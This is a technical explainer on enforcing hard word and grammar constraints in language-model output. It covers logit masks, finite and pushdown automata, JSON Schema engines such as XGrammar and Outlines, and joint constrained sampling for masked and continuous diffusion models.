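# Hard word and grammar constraints on text generated as continuous vectors

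## How text models turn numbers into tokens, and what a hard constraint is

Constrained text generation forces a language model's output to meet a formal condition. For example, software that passes the output to a database or payment service may accept only valid JSON, a bracketed text format that programs use to exchange data, and a publisher may want to ban certain words. The condition is a *hard constraint* if every output must meet it. Training a model on well-formed examples, or asking for the correct form in the prompt, makes that form likely but does not guarantee it.

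Most language models in use write one token, a small unit of text, at a time, and an engineer can rule out a token by setting its probability to zero just before the model chooses. Other models compute a passage as a set of continuous vectors and convert these into text at the end. They don't choose tokens during most of this process, so this method can't be used there, and researchers have proposed several other places to apply the constraint.

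### Tokens, scores and vectors

The units are *tokens*: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A model's *vocabulary* is its fixed list of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, use a list of 131,072 tokens for Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA. For a given position in the text, the network computes one score, or *logit*, per token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

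$$p_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No finite logit gives a probability of zero, so an unmodified softmax leaves every token possible. A *logit mask* bans a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero and raises the other tokens' probabilities in proportion. Banning the top token in this example leaves the other two with about 0.73 and 0.27.

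An *embedding* is the vector that stands for a token inside the network. In Sigma's diffusion process it has only 16 numbers.

### Three ways to produce a text

An *autoregressive model* writes from left to right. The network reads the tokens so far and computes logits for the next one, a sampler draws a token from the softmax, and the loop starts again with the text one token longer. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, write the probability of a whole text $w$ accordingly as a product:

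$$p(w) = p(w_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token and then chooses one, and a logit mask is applied at that point.

A *masked diffusion model* starts from a row of blanks. At each step the network computes a separate softmax for every blank position. The sampler fills some of the blanks, often those where the top token has the highest probability, and the network runs again on the partly filled row. This repeats until no blanks remain. Token probabilities are available at every step here too, but the sampler chooses several tokens at once, and each position's distribution doesn't depend on the tokens drawn elsewhere in the same step. This *factorized prediction* can produce tokens that don't belong together. Suppose two blanks should hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The first blank is equally likely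 to be "New" or "Los", and the second "York" or "Angeles", so half of all draws come out as "New Angeles" or "Los York". Chavan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Flow Language Models*, note that independent prediction can lower quality when a decoder commits many tokens at once.

A *continuous diffusion model* starts from random vectors, one per position, and moves all of them a little at each step. Diffusion-LM, the model that Li and colleagues built, is an early example. In training, one adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of real text and fits a network to reverse the damage. Generation then counts down from pure noise at $t = T$ to clean vectors at $t = 0$:

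$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $x_t$ holds the vectors for all positions, the network supplies the mean $\mu$, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise $\epsilon$ the sampler adds. Flow models, which count as continuous diffusion models below, can omit the noise term, so that each step adds only a learned velocity times a small time increment.

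Until generation ends, the state is a set of vectors, most of which don't match any token's embedding. Diffusion-LM computes token probabilities only at the final conversion. Several models from 2026 compute them at every step, but use them to average embeddings into a target for the next step. The sampler still doesn't pick any tokens until the vectors are finished.

### The rounding step

The final conversion of vectors into tokens, the *rounding step*, takes two common forms. Nearest-embedding rounding compares each vector with every entry $e_v$ in the embedding table and outputs the closest token. Softmax rounding computes logits from the vectors and takes the most probable token at each position. Li and colleagues train it as a product of separate distributions, $p(w \mid x_0) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid x_i)$. The two forms agree if the logits are the dot products $x_i \cdot e_v$ and all embeddings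 have the same length, because the squared distance

$$\lVert x_i - e_v \rVert^2 = \lVert x_i \rVert^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot e_v + \lVert e_v \rVert^2$$

is then smallest exactly where the dot product is largest. Otherwise they can pick different tokens.

Li and colleagues found that the generated vectors failed to settle on a single word's embedding, so rounding them to tokens could introduce errors. Their main remedy was to train the network to predict the clean embeddings directly at every noise level. They also added a *clamping* trick, which replaces the predicted vectors with their nearest embeddings during the intermediate steps. Both methods reduce rounding errors, but neither enforces constraints between positions. Rounding chooses each token separately, so it can't ensure that a bracket opened at position 3 closes by position 40.

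Geometry also explains why the vectors alone do not give exact exclusion. Nearest-embedding rounding divides the space into cells, one per token, and a text corresponds to a combination of cells. Gaussian noise has some chance of reaching any region with positive volume. If the last update adds such noise, every text whose tokens all have cells with positive volume keeps a probability above zero, though it may be extremely small.

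### From a banned token to a classifier's verdict

The easiest constraint is a *banned token*, because each position can be checked separately. A *banned string* is harder because it may span several tokens, and the same characters can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so the check has to take into account the text just before each position.

A *required word at a position* shows that the ranking depends on the generator. A masked diffusion model can start with the word in place and fill in the rest. An autoregressive model can be made to emit the word when it reaches that position, but it will have generated everything to the left without conditioning on it. Li and colleagues point out that such models cannot directly condition on text to the right of the position being generated.

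The next type of constraint is the *regular expression*, a pattern built from sequence, alternatives and repetition, such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits". The set of texts that a regular expression describes is called a *regular language*, and a *finite automaton* is a machine that recognizes such a set. It has a finite set of states, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and token, and a set of accepting states. It reads the text once from left to right and accepts it if it stops in an accepting state. The automaton below rejects any text in which the token DROP comes directly before the token TABLE, a pair that deletes a table in the database language SQL.

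| State | On DROP | On TABLE | On any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: start, accepting | B | A | A |
| B: last token was DROP, accepting | B | C | A |
| C: the pair has occurred, rejecting | C | C | C |

On the text DROP DROP TABLE, it moves from state A to B, stays in B, and ends in C. It stores only its current state, which determines which next tokens are safe even after a thousand tokens.

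The automaton in the example can be bypassed because many SQL systems treat a comment as blank space. A command with a comment between the two words would pass the automaton and still delete the table. A hard constraint applies exactly to the strings it specifies, so whoever writes it has to specify the right ones. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that guarantees automaton constraints in diffusion models, and warns that a constrained generator can still produce tool calls that are syntactically valid and malicious.

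A finite automaton cannot match brackets that nest without limit. An automaton with $n$ states that reads $n$ opening brackets passes through $n+1$ depths, counting zero, so it must be in the same state at two of them. From then on it treats those two depths alike, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. A *context-free grammar* can handle unlimited nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. The rule $S \rightarrow (\,S\,)\,S$, together with a rule that replaces $S$ with nothing, generates every balanced string of brackets. Full JSON and most programming languages need a grammar of this kind. Capping the depth makes bracket matching regular again, with an automaton that grows with the cap.

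Hardest of all are properties that no grammar defines, such as politeness or the absence of threats. Here a *classifier*, a second model that scores texts, stands in for the definition. Li and colleagues use it softly, weighting each text by the probability that it has the wanted property $c$:

$$p(w \mid c) \propto p(w)\,p(c \mid w)$$

A threshold on the score, used as a hard constraint, would guarantee only that the text passes the classifier, even if it were enforced perfectly. The first half of a text also doesn't reliably show how the whole text will score.

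### Four different promises

A claim to "enforce" a constraint can mean different things. An *exclusion guarantee* means that the generator has exactly zero probability of emitting a forbidden text. A generator that never emits anything meets this guarantee, so one also wants a *completion guarantee*, which means that the generator does emit an allowed text within its length or time budget.

Keeping a partial output extendable to a valid text does not guarantee completion. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, reduce the problem to checking whether a partial output can still become a valid text. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) uses the same idea to define a constraint as reliable if the intermediate output stays extendable at every decoding step. Like most earlier work on autoregressive models, this definition does not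 account for the maximum length. A generator could therefore keep opening brackets, remain extendable throughout, and reach the limit with all of them open. Such limits are common. Chavan and colleagues, for example, stop at 1,024 tokens in most of their tests and at 512 on school mathematics. At the limit, the system must either release a broken text and lose exclusion, or withhold it and lose completion.

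A *satisfaction rate* is the share of generated samples that meet the constraint. A measured rate of 100 percent does not guarantee that every future sample will meet it. If each sample had a one in ten thousand chance of failing, a test of a thousand independent samples would still have no failures about nine times in ten.

*Faithfulness* concerns the texts that remain. A program that prints an empty pair of JSON braces every time never breaks the format, always finishes, and scores 100 percent, and nobody would want it. A faithful method samples from the model's own distribution with the forbidden texts removed and the rest scaled up. For a set $A$ of allowed texts,

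$$p(w \mid w \in A) = \frac{p(w)}{p(A)} \quad \text{for } w \in A,$$

and zero for everything else. The difficulty is in $p(A)$, a sum over all allowed texts, which is usually far too long to compute directly.

### Continuous models in 2026

These distinctions matter mainly if continuous models write good text, and for some years they lagged behind. The 2023 paper on Plaid, a continuous model, reported that it needed about 64 times the computation of an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. In 2026 several groups claimed, using different measures, that continuous models had matched discrete diffusion models, which work on tokens directly and include masked diffusion models.

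Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LangFlow*, tested a 130-million-parameter model. Their main measure is generative perplexity, which is how predictable the generated text is to another model, here GPT-2 Large; lower is better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, LangFlow scores 36.5, against 104.9 for MDLM, a standard masked diffusion model. LangFlow's result is weaker on ordinary perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. Its upper bound is 24.6, 32.2 or 33.3, depending on the estimator, and MDLM's is 23.2. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that LangFlow's samples have lower entropy than those of some discrete models. Less varied text can be easier to predict, so generative perplexity probably makes LangFlow look somewhat better than it is.

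The same doubt applies to ELF. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, built versions with 105 to 652 million parameters and report a generative perplexity of 24 in 32 steps for the smallest. They give no perplexity on real text. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, scored ELF's samples with MAUVE, a measure that also reflects diversity, and found that they scored well below those of most competing models. Their own model, RePlaid, updates Plaid with a modern architecture. At about 100 million parameters, it has a perplexity bound of 22.1 on OpenWebText, slightly better than the 23.1 of a retrained MDLM, a discrete diffusion model. In their scaling study, RePlaid needs 20 times the computation of an autoregressive model to reach equal loss, compared with 14 times for MDLM and 22 times for Duo, another discrete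 model. This supports parity between continuous and discrete diffusion, but both need far more computation than autoregressive training to reach the same loss.

Larger models followed in October 2026. Sigma, with 8 billion parameters, averages 71.16 on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 70.22 for a masked diffusion model of the same size. Sigma starts from autoregressive weights and uses 256 steps for every block of 32 tokens to reach that score. After instruction tuning, the two kinds of model score about the same. Chavan and colleagues adapted existing autoregressive models of up to 8 billion parameters. At 7 billion, their flow decoding in blocks of four tokens outperforms the autoregressive baseline they fine-tuned on the same data. The developers ran all these comparisons themselves. Even so, the evidence that continuous models can write competent text at useful sizes looks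 much stronger than it did a year earlier.

Generating text in blocks changes the constraint problem slightly, because the tokens of each block are fixed before the next block begins. A system can therefore check or mask tokens between blocks, but within a block the model still updates the vectors without choosing any tokens.

Better text quality doesn't guarantee that a model follows rules exactly, either. The best LangFlow variant solves 76 percent of hard Sudoku puzzles, well above Duo's 52.1 percent, but still fails on the rest. When Yang and colleagues compressed Sigma's sampling into a few steps, syntax errors appeared in its code. A grammar could rule out such errors if there were a suitable place to apply it. Should a system enforce the constraint at each token, jointly at each parallel step, on the vectors as they move (by steering or projection), at the rounding step, or in a check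 on the finished text?

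## The case for masking each token as it is chosen

Constrained decoders for autoregressive models apply the constraint as the sampler chooses each token. The text so far is already fixed, so a program can work out which next tokens would break the rule. Masking those tokens needs no retraining and avoids generating whole texts only to discard them.

### Why the probability is exactly zero

Let $b$ be a banned token. The mask replaces its logit with minus infinity before the softmax, so

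$$e^{\ell_b} = e^{-\infty} = 0$$

$$p_b = \frac{e^{\ell_b}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}} = \frac{0}{\sum_{u \neq b} e^{\ell_u}} = 0$$

The only condition is that at least one token stays allowed, so that the denominator is positive. The prompt and the weights determine the original logits, but the mask overwrites the banned token's logit whatever its value was. A user therefore cannot get the banned token by writing a prompt that raises its logit.

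The result extends to whole texts because an autoregressive model's probability for a text is a product with one factor per token. If the mask bans any token of the text at its position, that token's factor is zero, so the product is zero. This guarantee holds for any such model, as long as the program that computes the mask is correct.

### From a schema to a mask

*Grammar-constrained decoding* uses such masks to enforce a format. The user typically supplies a *JSON Schema*, a description of which fields a JSON output must have and what each may contain. The software then proceeds as follows:

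1. It compiles the schema into a finite automaton. If the format allows unlimited nesting, it uses a *pushdown automaton* instead, which adds a stack to keep track of the open brackets and unfinished rules.
2. It feeds the tokens generated so far through the automaton and keeps the current state.
3. It checks where each token in the vocabulary would lead, and masks every token after which no valid text is possible. It allows the special token that ends the text only in an accepting state.
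4. The softmax renormalizes the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. The sampler draws a token, and the process returns to step 2 until it draws the end token.

For step 3, *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as *live* if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and as *dead* otherwise. The mask bans every token that leads to a dead state.

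*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates the procedure with floating-point numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". The first mask bans only "A". If the sampler then draws ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the next mask also bans "." and ".2". If the sampler draws "1" instead, the next mask again bans only "A".

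Renormalizing one step at a time preserves the odds between the allowed tokens, but it can distort the odds between whole texts. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues give an example in which a string gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

### Making the mask fast

Computing a mask by testing every token in the vocabulary at every step is slow when the vocabulary is large. Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. Willard and Louf, whose method underlies the software library Outlines, avoid most of this work by preparing an index that lists the tokens the automaton can read from each of its states. During generation, the program only looks up the current state, and the average time this takes doesn't grow with the vocabulary. At that time, Guidance, a competing library, matched the pattern from the beginning of the output for every token at every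 step.

A complete index isn't possible for a pushdown automaton, because its stack can grow without limit. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) instead combines a parser with a precomputed table. The parser works out which kinds of symbol may come next, such as a number or an opening bracket, and the table lists the tokens that can begin or continue each kind. In one of the paper's examples, a model translating questions into formulas generates a nonexistent function, "math_area". With SynCode, the mask removes "_area" after "math", and the model continues with "_sqrt", which the grammar allows.

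Ugare and colleagues prove that SynCode always keeps the valid tokens, but that it rejects every invalid token only under specific conditions. Exclusion depends on this second property. In their tests, SynCode removed 96.07 percent of syntax errors in Python and Go code on average. The remaining errors occurred because the model reached the length limit before finishing.

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine that can check most tokens without looking at the whole stack. For Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens, fewer than 1 percent, require the whole stack. Checking in advance what can follow each grammar rule reduces this to 120. Before generation starts, XGrammar stores whether each of the other tokens is allowed. It computes the rest of the mask while the graphics processor runs the model.

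Guidance later became faster than unconstrained generation. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, Guidance can insert the text without running the model for each token. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 6.37 milliseconds per token for Guidance on function-call schemas, against 15.40 for the unconstrained model. Outlines took 30.33 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

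Compilation speed has become more important because AI agents may have dozens or hundreds of tools, with a different selection for each request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the parts that different schemas share and postpones some of the compilation until generation. On tool calls, compilation takes about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar, and total response time stays within 6 percent of unconstrained generation. llguidance, an engine from the Guidance project, adds about 250 microseconds per token in one tool-call format and over 1,000 in another. These figures all come from XGrammar-2's own tests.

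Speed still depends on the grammar. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) left XGrammar out of its SQL tests because XGrammar took up to 20 seconds per token. On JSON, however, masking was much faster than repeated attempts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, generating ten unconstrained outputs and keeping a valid one took 17.4 seconds per prompt and succeeded for 92 percent of prompts. Masking with XGrammar took 1.6 seconds per prompt and produced valid JSON for 93 percent.

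### Banning a string

A publisher who bans a word wants to exclude a string of characters, however the model divides it into tokens. If the vocabulary consists of "cat", "ca", "t", "c" and "at", masking the token "cat" still lets the model write the word as "ca" followed by "t" or as "c" followed by "at". The mask also makes "ca" and "c" more likely at that step, because renormalization gives them part of the probability that "cat" lost.

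*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses the same word to explain why an automaton for a required format must accept every tokenization of an allowed string. If the automaton leaves one out, the method ignores some valid outputs. An omission is worse for a ban, because overlooking a single tokenization breaks the guarantee that the banned string is excluded.

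The solution is to define the automaton on characters and then work out how each token changes its state. This ban needs only three states, for text ending in "c", in "ca" or in neither. The table below shows the result of running each token's characters through the automaton in order from each state. If the characters complete "cat", the token is banned; otherwise, the entry gives the next state.

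| State | "cat" | "ca" | "t" | "c" | "at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: text ends in neither | banned | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1: text ends in "c" | banned | 2 | 0 | 1 | banned |
| 2: text ends in "ca" | banned | 2 | banned | 1 | 0 |

The token "at" is harmless at the start of a text but completes the banned word when it follows "c", so the mask bans "at" only in state 1. It bans "t" only in state 2 for the same reason. These two bans and the ban on "cat" in every state cover all three tokenizations.

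With a larger vocabulary, the same procedure also bans tokens that contain the string, such as "cats" and "education". If the publisher wants to ban only the separate word, the automaton must also check the neighboring characters. An *Aho–Corasick automaton* tracks many strings at once. In XGrammar-2, Li and colleagues use one to recognize the tags that open a tool call in free text. The engine then starts to enforce that tool's format.

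The division into tokens can also create dead ends. Suppose a format allows only the strings "cat" and "tac", and the vocabulary contains "t" but neither "a" nor "ac". A check on characters would permit "t" as the first token, since "tac" begins with it. The mask would then ban every token at the next step, leaving the softmax with a denominator of zero. Vocabularies usually prevent this by including every single character or byte. A decoder can also avoid it by testing for dead states after converting the automaton to tokens.

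### Valid so far, but unfinished

The end token is available only in an accepting state, so every output that ends with it is valid. But the length limit can stop generation earlier, which can leave a JSON object invalid because it lacks its closing brace. Stopping early doesn't violate the ban on "cat", since a text without the word still lacks it when cut short.

Collura and colleagues tested four masking tools, Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and SynCode, on 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, which they considered more than enough for the expected answers. Across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the tools produced valid JSON in 88 to 96 percent of cases. SynCode failed in 6 to 12 percent, although Ugare and colleagues had found no syntax errors in its JSON when they tested other models on the same dataset. Kim and colleagues also report that masking tools can stall when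 the token limit is tight.

An ordinary mask shows which tokens are allowed next but not how many are needed to finish the text. For each state of the parser, including its stack, the decoder by Collura and colleagues calculates a number of tokens that is sufficient to finish, and it bans any token after which this number would exceed the remaining budget. Suppose three brackets are open, four tokens remain, and each closing bracket takes one token. Opening another bracket would leave three tokens to close four brackets, so the decoder bans it.

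They prove that the decoder returns a valid output whenever the number calculated for the starting state is within the budget. If it isn't, the decoder reports that it can't guarantee completion. In their tests, all outputs were valid JSON and met their schemas. Token masking can therefore guarantee completion, but this decoder was slower than XGrammar, taking about 4 seconds per output on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared with 1.6. Preparation took 0.29 seconds for an average JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for an SQL grammar with up to three nested queries.

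Raising the token limit solves only part of the problem. When Collura and colleagues raised it to as much as 4,096 tokens, the share of outputs that met the schema hardly improved, even where all of them were valid JSON. They attribute this to the missing lookahead, which explains unfinished outputs. But a finished JSON object can violate its schema only if the mask allowed something the schema forbids.

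### How much of a schema the engines enforce

No engine that Geng and colleagues tested supports every JSON Schema feature. Their benchmark contains 9,558 schemas from public code, software interfaces and similar sources. Each cell below gives the percentage of schemas that an engine accepted without an error, and the percentage for which it then produced an output that passed a standard validator. "llama.cpp" is a program for running models locally. The hosted services from OpenAI and Google used their own models, while the other rows used a small Llama model.

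| Engine | Function calls | Easy GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Google Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 |

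OpenAI's service rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but nearly all those it accepted led to valid outputs. Geng and colleagues conclude that the commercial providers support only features they can enforce reliably. This policy is safer for an exclusion guarantee because the caller learns immediately that the schema is unsupported. Some of the failures in the table are time-outs, especially for Outlines, which often exceeded the 40-second limit.

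A more direct test uses the official suite for JSON Schema validators, which has examples of valid and invalid JSON in 45 categories. Geng and colleagues call an engine *under-constrained* if it permits invalid JSON. XGrammar permitted invalid JSON at least once in 38 categories, Outlines in 8, llama.cpp in 7 and Guidance in 1. XGrammar rarely refused to compile a schema, while Outlines and llama.cpp had compilation errors in most categories. These failures to reject invalid JSON don't contradict the proof about masked tokens, because the engines had failed to mask the tokens. Guidance's best overall score calls for some caution because its own project publishes the benchmark, although the maintainers of JSON Schema wrote the test suite.

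These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since then, but the problem was still present in August 2026. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used the same 100 JSON tasks as Collura and colleagues. Its conversion script could not turn five of the schemas into equivalent grammars, so the decoder enforced only general JSON syntax for those five. In Collura and colleagues' tests with 120 tokens, between 77 and 90 percent of the outputs from the four masking engines met their schemas.

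### What the providers promise

Applying a mask requires access to the logits before the sampler chooses a token. Customers of a hosted model generally don't have that access, so they depend on the provider to apply the mask. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says that the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema" and that developers don't need to validate the format or retry. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also guarantees compliance with the schema through constrained decoding. Anthropic offers the same kind of enforcement for tool call parameters, which it calls strict tool use.

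The guarantees have exceptions. The model may refuse a request on safety grounds and return a refusal instead of the requested data. Software can detect OpenAI's refusals, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes libraries that parse them. For Anthropic's service, an unsigned web page, *Structured generation hidden complexity thresholds*, lists refusals and outputs that reach the token limit as exceptions. This account is second-hand, but the truncation exception is what one would expect from a mask that doesn't account for the token limit.

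Providers also restrict which schemas they accept. Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosted models, allows at most 12 optional properties per schema, including those in nested objects. It also rejects patterns with *backreferences*, which require an earlier piece of text to appear again. A finite automaton can't check for this repetition when the text can be of unlimited length.

Before parsing the output, a program that uses such a service should therefore check why generation stopped. If it stopped because of a refusal or the token limit, the text may not match the schema even though every mask worked correctly.

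## The case for enforcing the constraint jointly at every parallel step

Token masks rely on a fixed text to the left, but a masked diffusion model fills several blank positions in one step, so the validity of each new token can depend on the others. Some researchers therefore apply the constraint to the whole text predicted at each step, removing invalid texts from the prediction instead of removing tokens from single positions.

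### Why separate masks fail

In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Meihua Dang and Stefano Ermon use decimal numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a text has two positions, and at each one the model gives the digit "1" and a decimal point a probability of 1/2 each. The strings "11", "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, but ".." is not. Drawing the two symbols independently produces each of the four strings with probability 1/4, so the result is invalid a quarter of the time.

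Masking each position separately can let invalid text through. For a two-character number, the masks have to permit a decimal point in the first position, because ".1" is valid, and in the second, because "1." is valid. Together they therefore permit "..". Banning the point from one position would prevent this, but it would also exclude a valid number. Separate masks allow every combination of the tokens they permit, and those combinations are rarely all valid.

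Another option is to go through the positions from left to right within each step and choose the most probable token that the automaton allows. In *DINGO*, Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind on LLaDA and Dream, two open masked diffusion models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The method produced more valid outputs than unconstrained generation in six of eight comparisons, but fewer when the two instruction-tuned models wrote JSON. There, it lowered the share of syntactically valid outputs from 91 to 79 percent for LLaDA and from 87 to 30 percent for Dream. Suresh and colleagues attribute the failures to the greedy choices and to outputs that were valid so far but unfinished.

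A new token can also conflict with tokens to its right, which a masked diffusion model may have already filled in. If the second position holds a point, a mask that checks only the text to the left still allows a point in the first.

### How far more steps help

A sampler can avoid these conflicts by filling one position per step, since each prediction then depends on all the tokens already chosen. But this takes one step per token, which loses the speed advantage of parallel generation.

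Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, show that the number of steps a masked diffusion model needs depends on the metric. For languages in which each token depends only on a few tokens before it, the model can reach near-optimal perplexity in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the length of the text. The *sequence error rate* is the probability that the model generates a text the language doesn't allow. For one hidden Markov model (a random process that moves between a finite number of hidden states and emits a token from each) with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, there is a constant $C$ such that a sampler taking $CL$ steps for a text of $L$ tokens still gets more than half of its texts wrong. Keeping the error rate below one half therefore requires a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the length.

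Their experiments show the same difference. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, about 64 steps gave perplexity similar to an autoregressive model's. But some sequences still contained errors even with 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive models made none.

*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves a bound on the sampling error after $T$ steps that is proportional to $1/T$. The bound is also proportional to the sum, over all positions, of how much information each token shares with the rest of the text. If this amount stays roughly constant per token, the sum grows with the length, and keeping the bound fixed again takes a number of steps proportional to the length.

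Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, measure the difficulty of a task by its *total correlation*:

$$C = \sum_i H(y_i) - H(y_1, \ldots, y_n)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. If the right answers are "1." and ".1", equally often, each position has one bit of uncertainty, and the pair also has only one bit in total because either symbol determines the other. The total correlation $C$ is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a factorized prediction made in one step is at least $C$, no matter how the model is trained.

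The positions in a shuffled list have a high total correlation because no item may appear twice. An ideal model that fills one position at a time always succeeds. For ten items, the formula of Kang and colleagues gives a success rate of 24.6 percent if the model fills two positions per step, and 0.04 percent if it fills all ten at once. LLaDA 1.5, which they fine-tuned on the task, followed the formula. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly but failed more often to shuffle them as they grew longer. Reversing a list has only one right answer, so an ideal model can predict every position separately.

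Filling only the positions where the model is confident can also fail. If the task is to replace one random item in a list of ten, each item has a 90 percent chance of staying. A sampler that takes the most probable token wherever the model is more than 80 percent confident will therefore keep all ten.

Errors also tend to persist. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that in plain masked diffusion, each position is either blank or filled, and the model never learns to revise a filled one. Some samplers turn tokens back into blanks so that the model can predict them again. Kang and colleagues tested two such samplers that need no extra training and found no improvement on their list tasks.

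### Finding the most probable valid text

These limits apply to a sampler that treats positions independently. DINGO, Suresh and colleagues' method, still takes a separate distribution for each position from the network, but it chooses the tokens together. In each block, it finds the most probable string that can still become a valid text.

Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability that the network gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and let $\delta(s,v)$ be the automaton's next state when it reads $v$ in state $s$. The automaton for the number example has five states:

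| State | On "1" | On "." |
|---|---|---|
| S: start | D | P |
| D: digits only, accepting | D | F |
| P: a point only | F | X |
| F: a digit and a point, accepting | F | X |
| X: dead | X | X |

A block of $d$ tokens has $|V|^d$ possible strings for a vocabulary of size $|V|$, far too many to compare one by one. But two beginnings that lead to the same state allow exactly the same endings, so DINGO needs to keep only the more probable of the two. This is *dynamic programming*. Starting with $W_0 = 1$ for the start state and zero for all others, DINGO computes the probability of the best route to each state after each position:

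$$W_i(s') = \max_{s,v:\;\delta(s,v)=s'} W_{i-1}(s)\,p_i(v)$$

It also records the token and previous state that gave each maximum. At the end of the block, it picks the live state with the highest value and follows the records back to recover the string.

Suppose the model gives the point a probability of 0.6 in the first position and 0.7 in the second. The most probable string is then "..", at 0.42. DINGO proceeds as follows:

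1. After one token, the best routes have probability 0.4 for state D and 0.6 for state P.
2. After two tokens, state D has $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ and the dead state X has $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$.
3. Two routes lead to state F: "1.", with probability 0.28, and ".1", with 0.18. DINGO keeps "1.".
4. It ignores X because X is dead, and returns "1.".

Greedy masking from left to right would have selected the decimal point first and produced ".1", a valid but less probable number.

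Some positions remain blank after each generation step. DINGO treats a blank as any possible token, so a blank can lead from a state to every state that some token leads to. A partly filled block is acceptable if at least one resulting path through the states ends in a live state.

The calculation takes $O(d\,|Q|\,(|Q|+|V|))$ operations for an automaton with $|Q|$ states, which is small compared with the network's computation. For the instruction-tuned LLaDA, the average time per JSON output rose from 6.70 to 6.78 seconds. Preparing the automaton took an average of 13 seconds per schema.

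In their abstract, Suresh and colleagues describe DINGO as "provably distribution-preserving", but this overstates what the algorithm does. DINGO is deterministic and always returns a string with the highest probability. In the example, it would return "1." every time, even though that string has less than half the total probability of all valid numbers. Users who want varied outputs need a method that samples.

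### Sampling from the valid texts

Dang and Ermon provide such a method. For a set $A$ of valid texts of length $L$, they restrict the factorized prediction to $A$:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i(w_i) \quad \text{for } w \in A, \qquad Z = \sum_{w \in A}\prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i(w_i)$$

All other texts have probability zero. If a position is already filled, $p_i$ gives its token a probability of one. $Z$ is the probability that an unconstrained draw would be valid, which is a sum over all valid texts. The sum is tractable here because the prediction treats positions independently and the automaton stores only its current state.

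The sampler first works backward through the text. For each state $s$, it computes $\beta_i(s)$, the probability that independent draws for the positions after $i$ would lead from $s$ to an accepting state. At the end, $\beta_L(s)$ is one for accepting states and zero for all others. The earlier values follow from

$$\beta_{i-1}(s) = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v))$$

The last value it computes, $\beta_0$ for the start state, equals $Z$.

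The sampler then draws the tokens from left to right. In state $s$, it chooses token $v$ for position $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v))}{\beta_{i-1}(s)}$$

and moves to the next state. A token that leaves no valid way to finish has $\beta_i = 0$, so the sampler can never choose it. Multiplying these fractions over the whole text cancels every intermediate $\beta$ and leaves $\prod_i p_i(w_i)/Z$, which is exactly $q(w)$.

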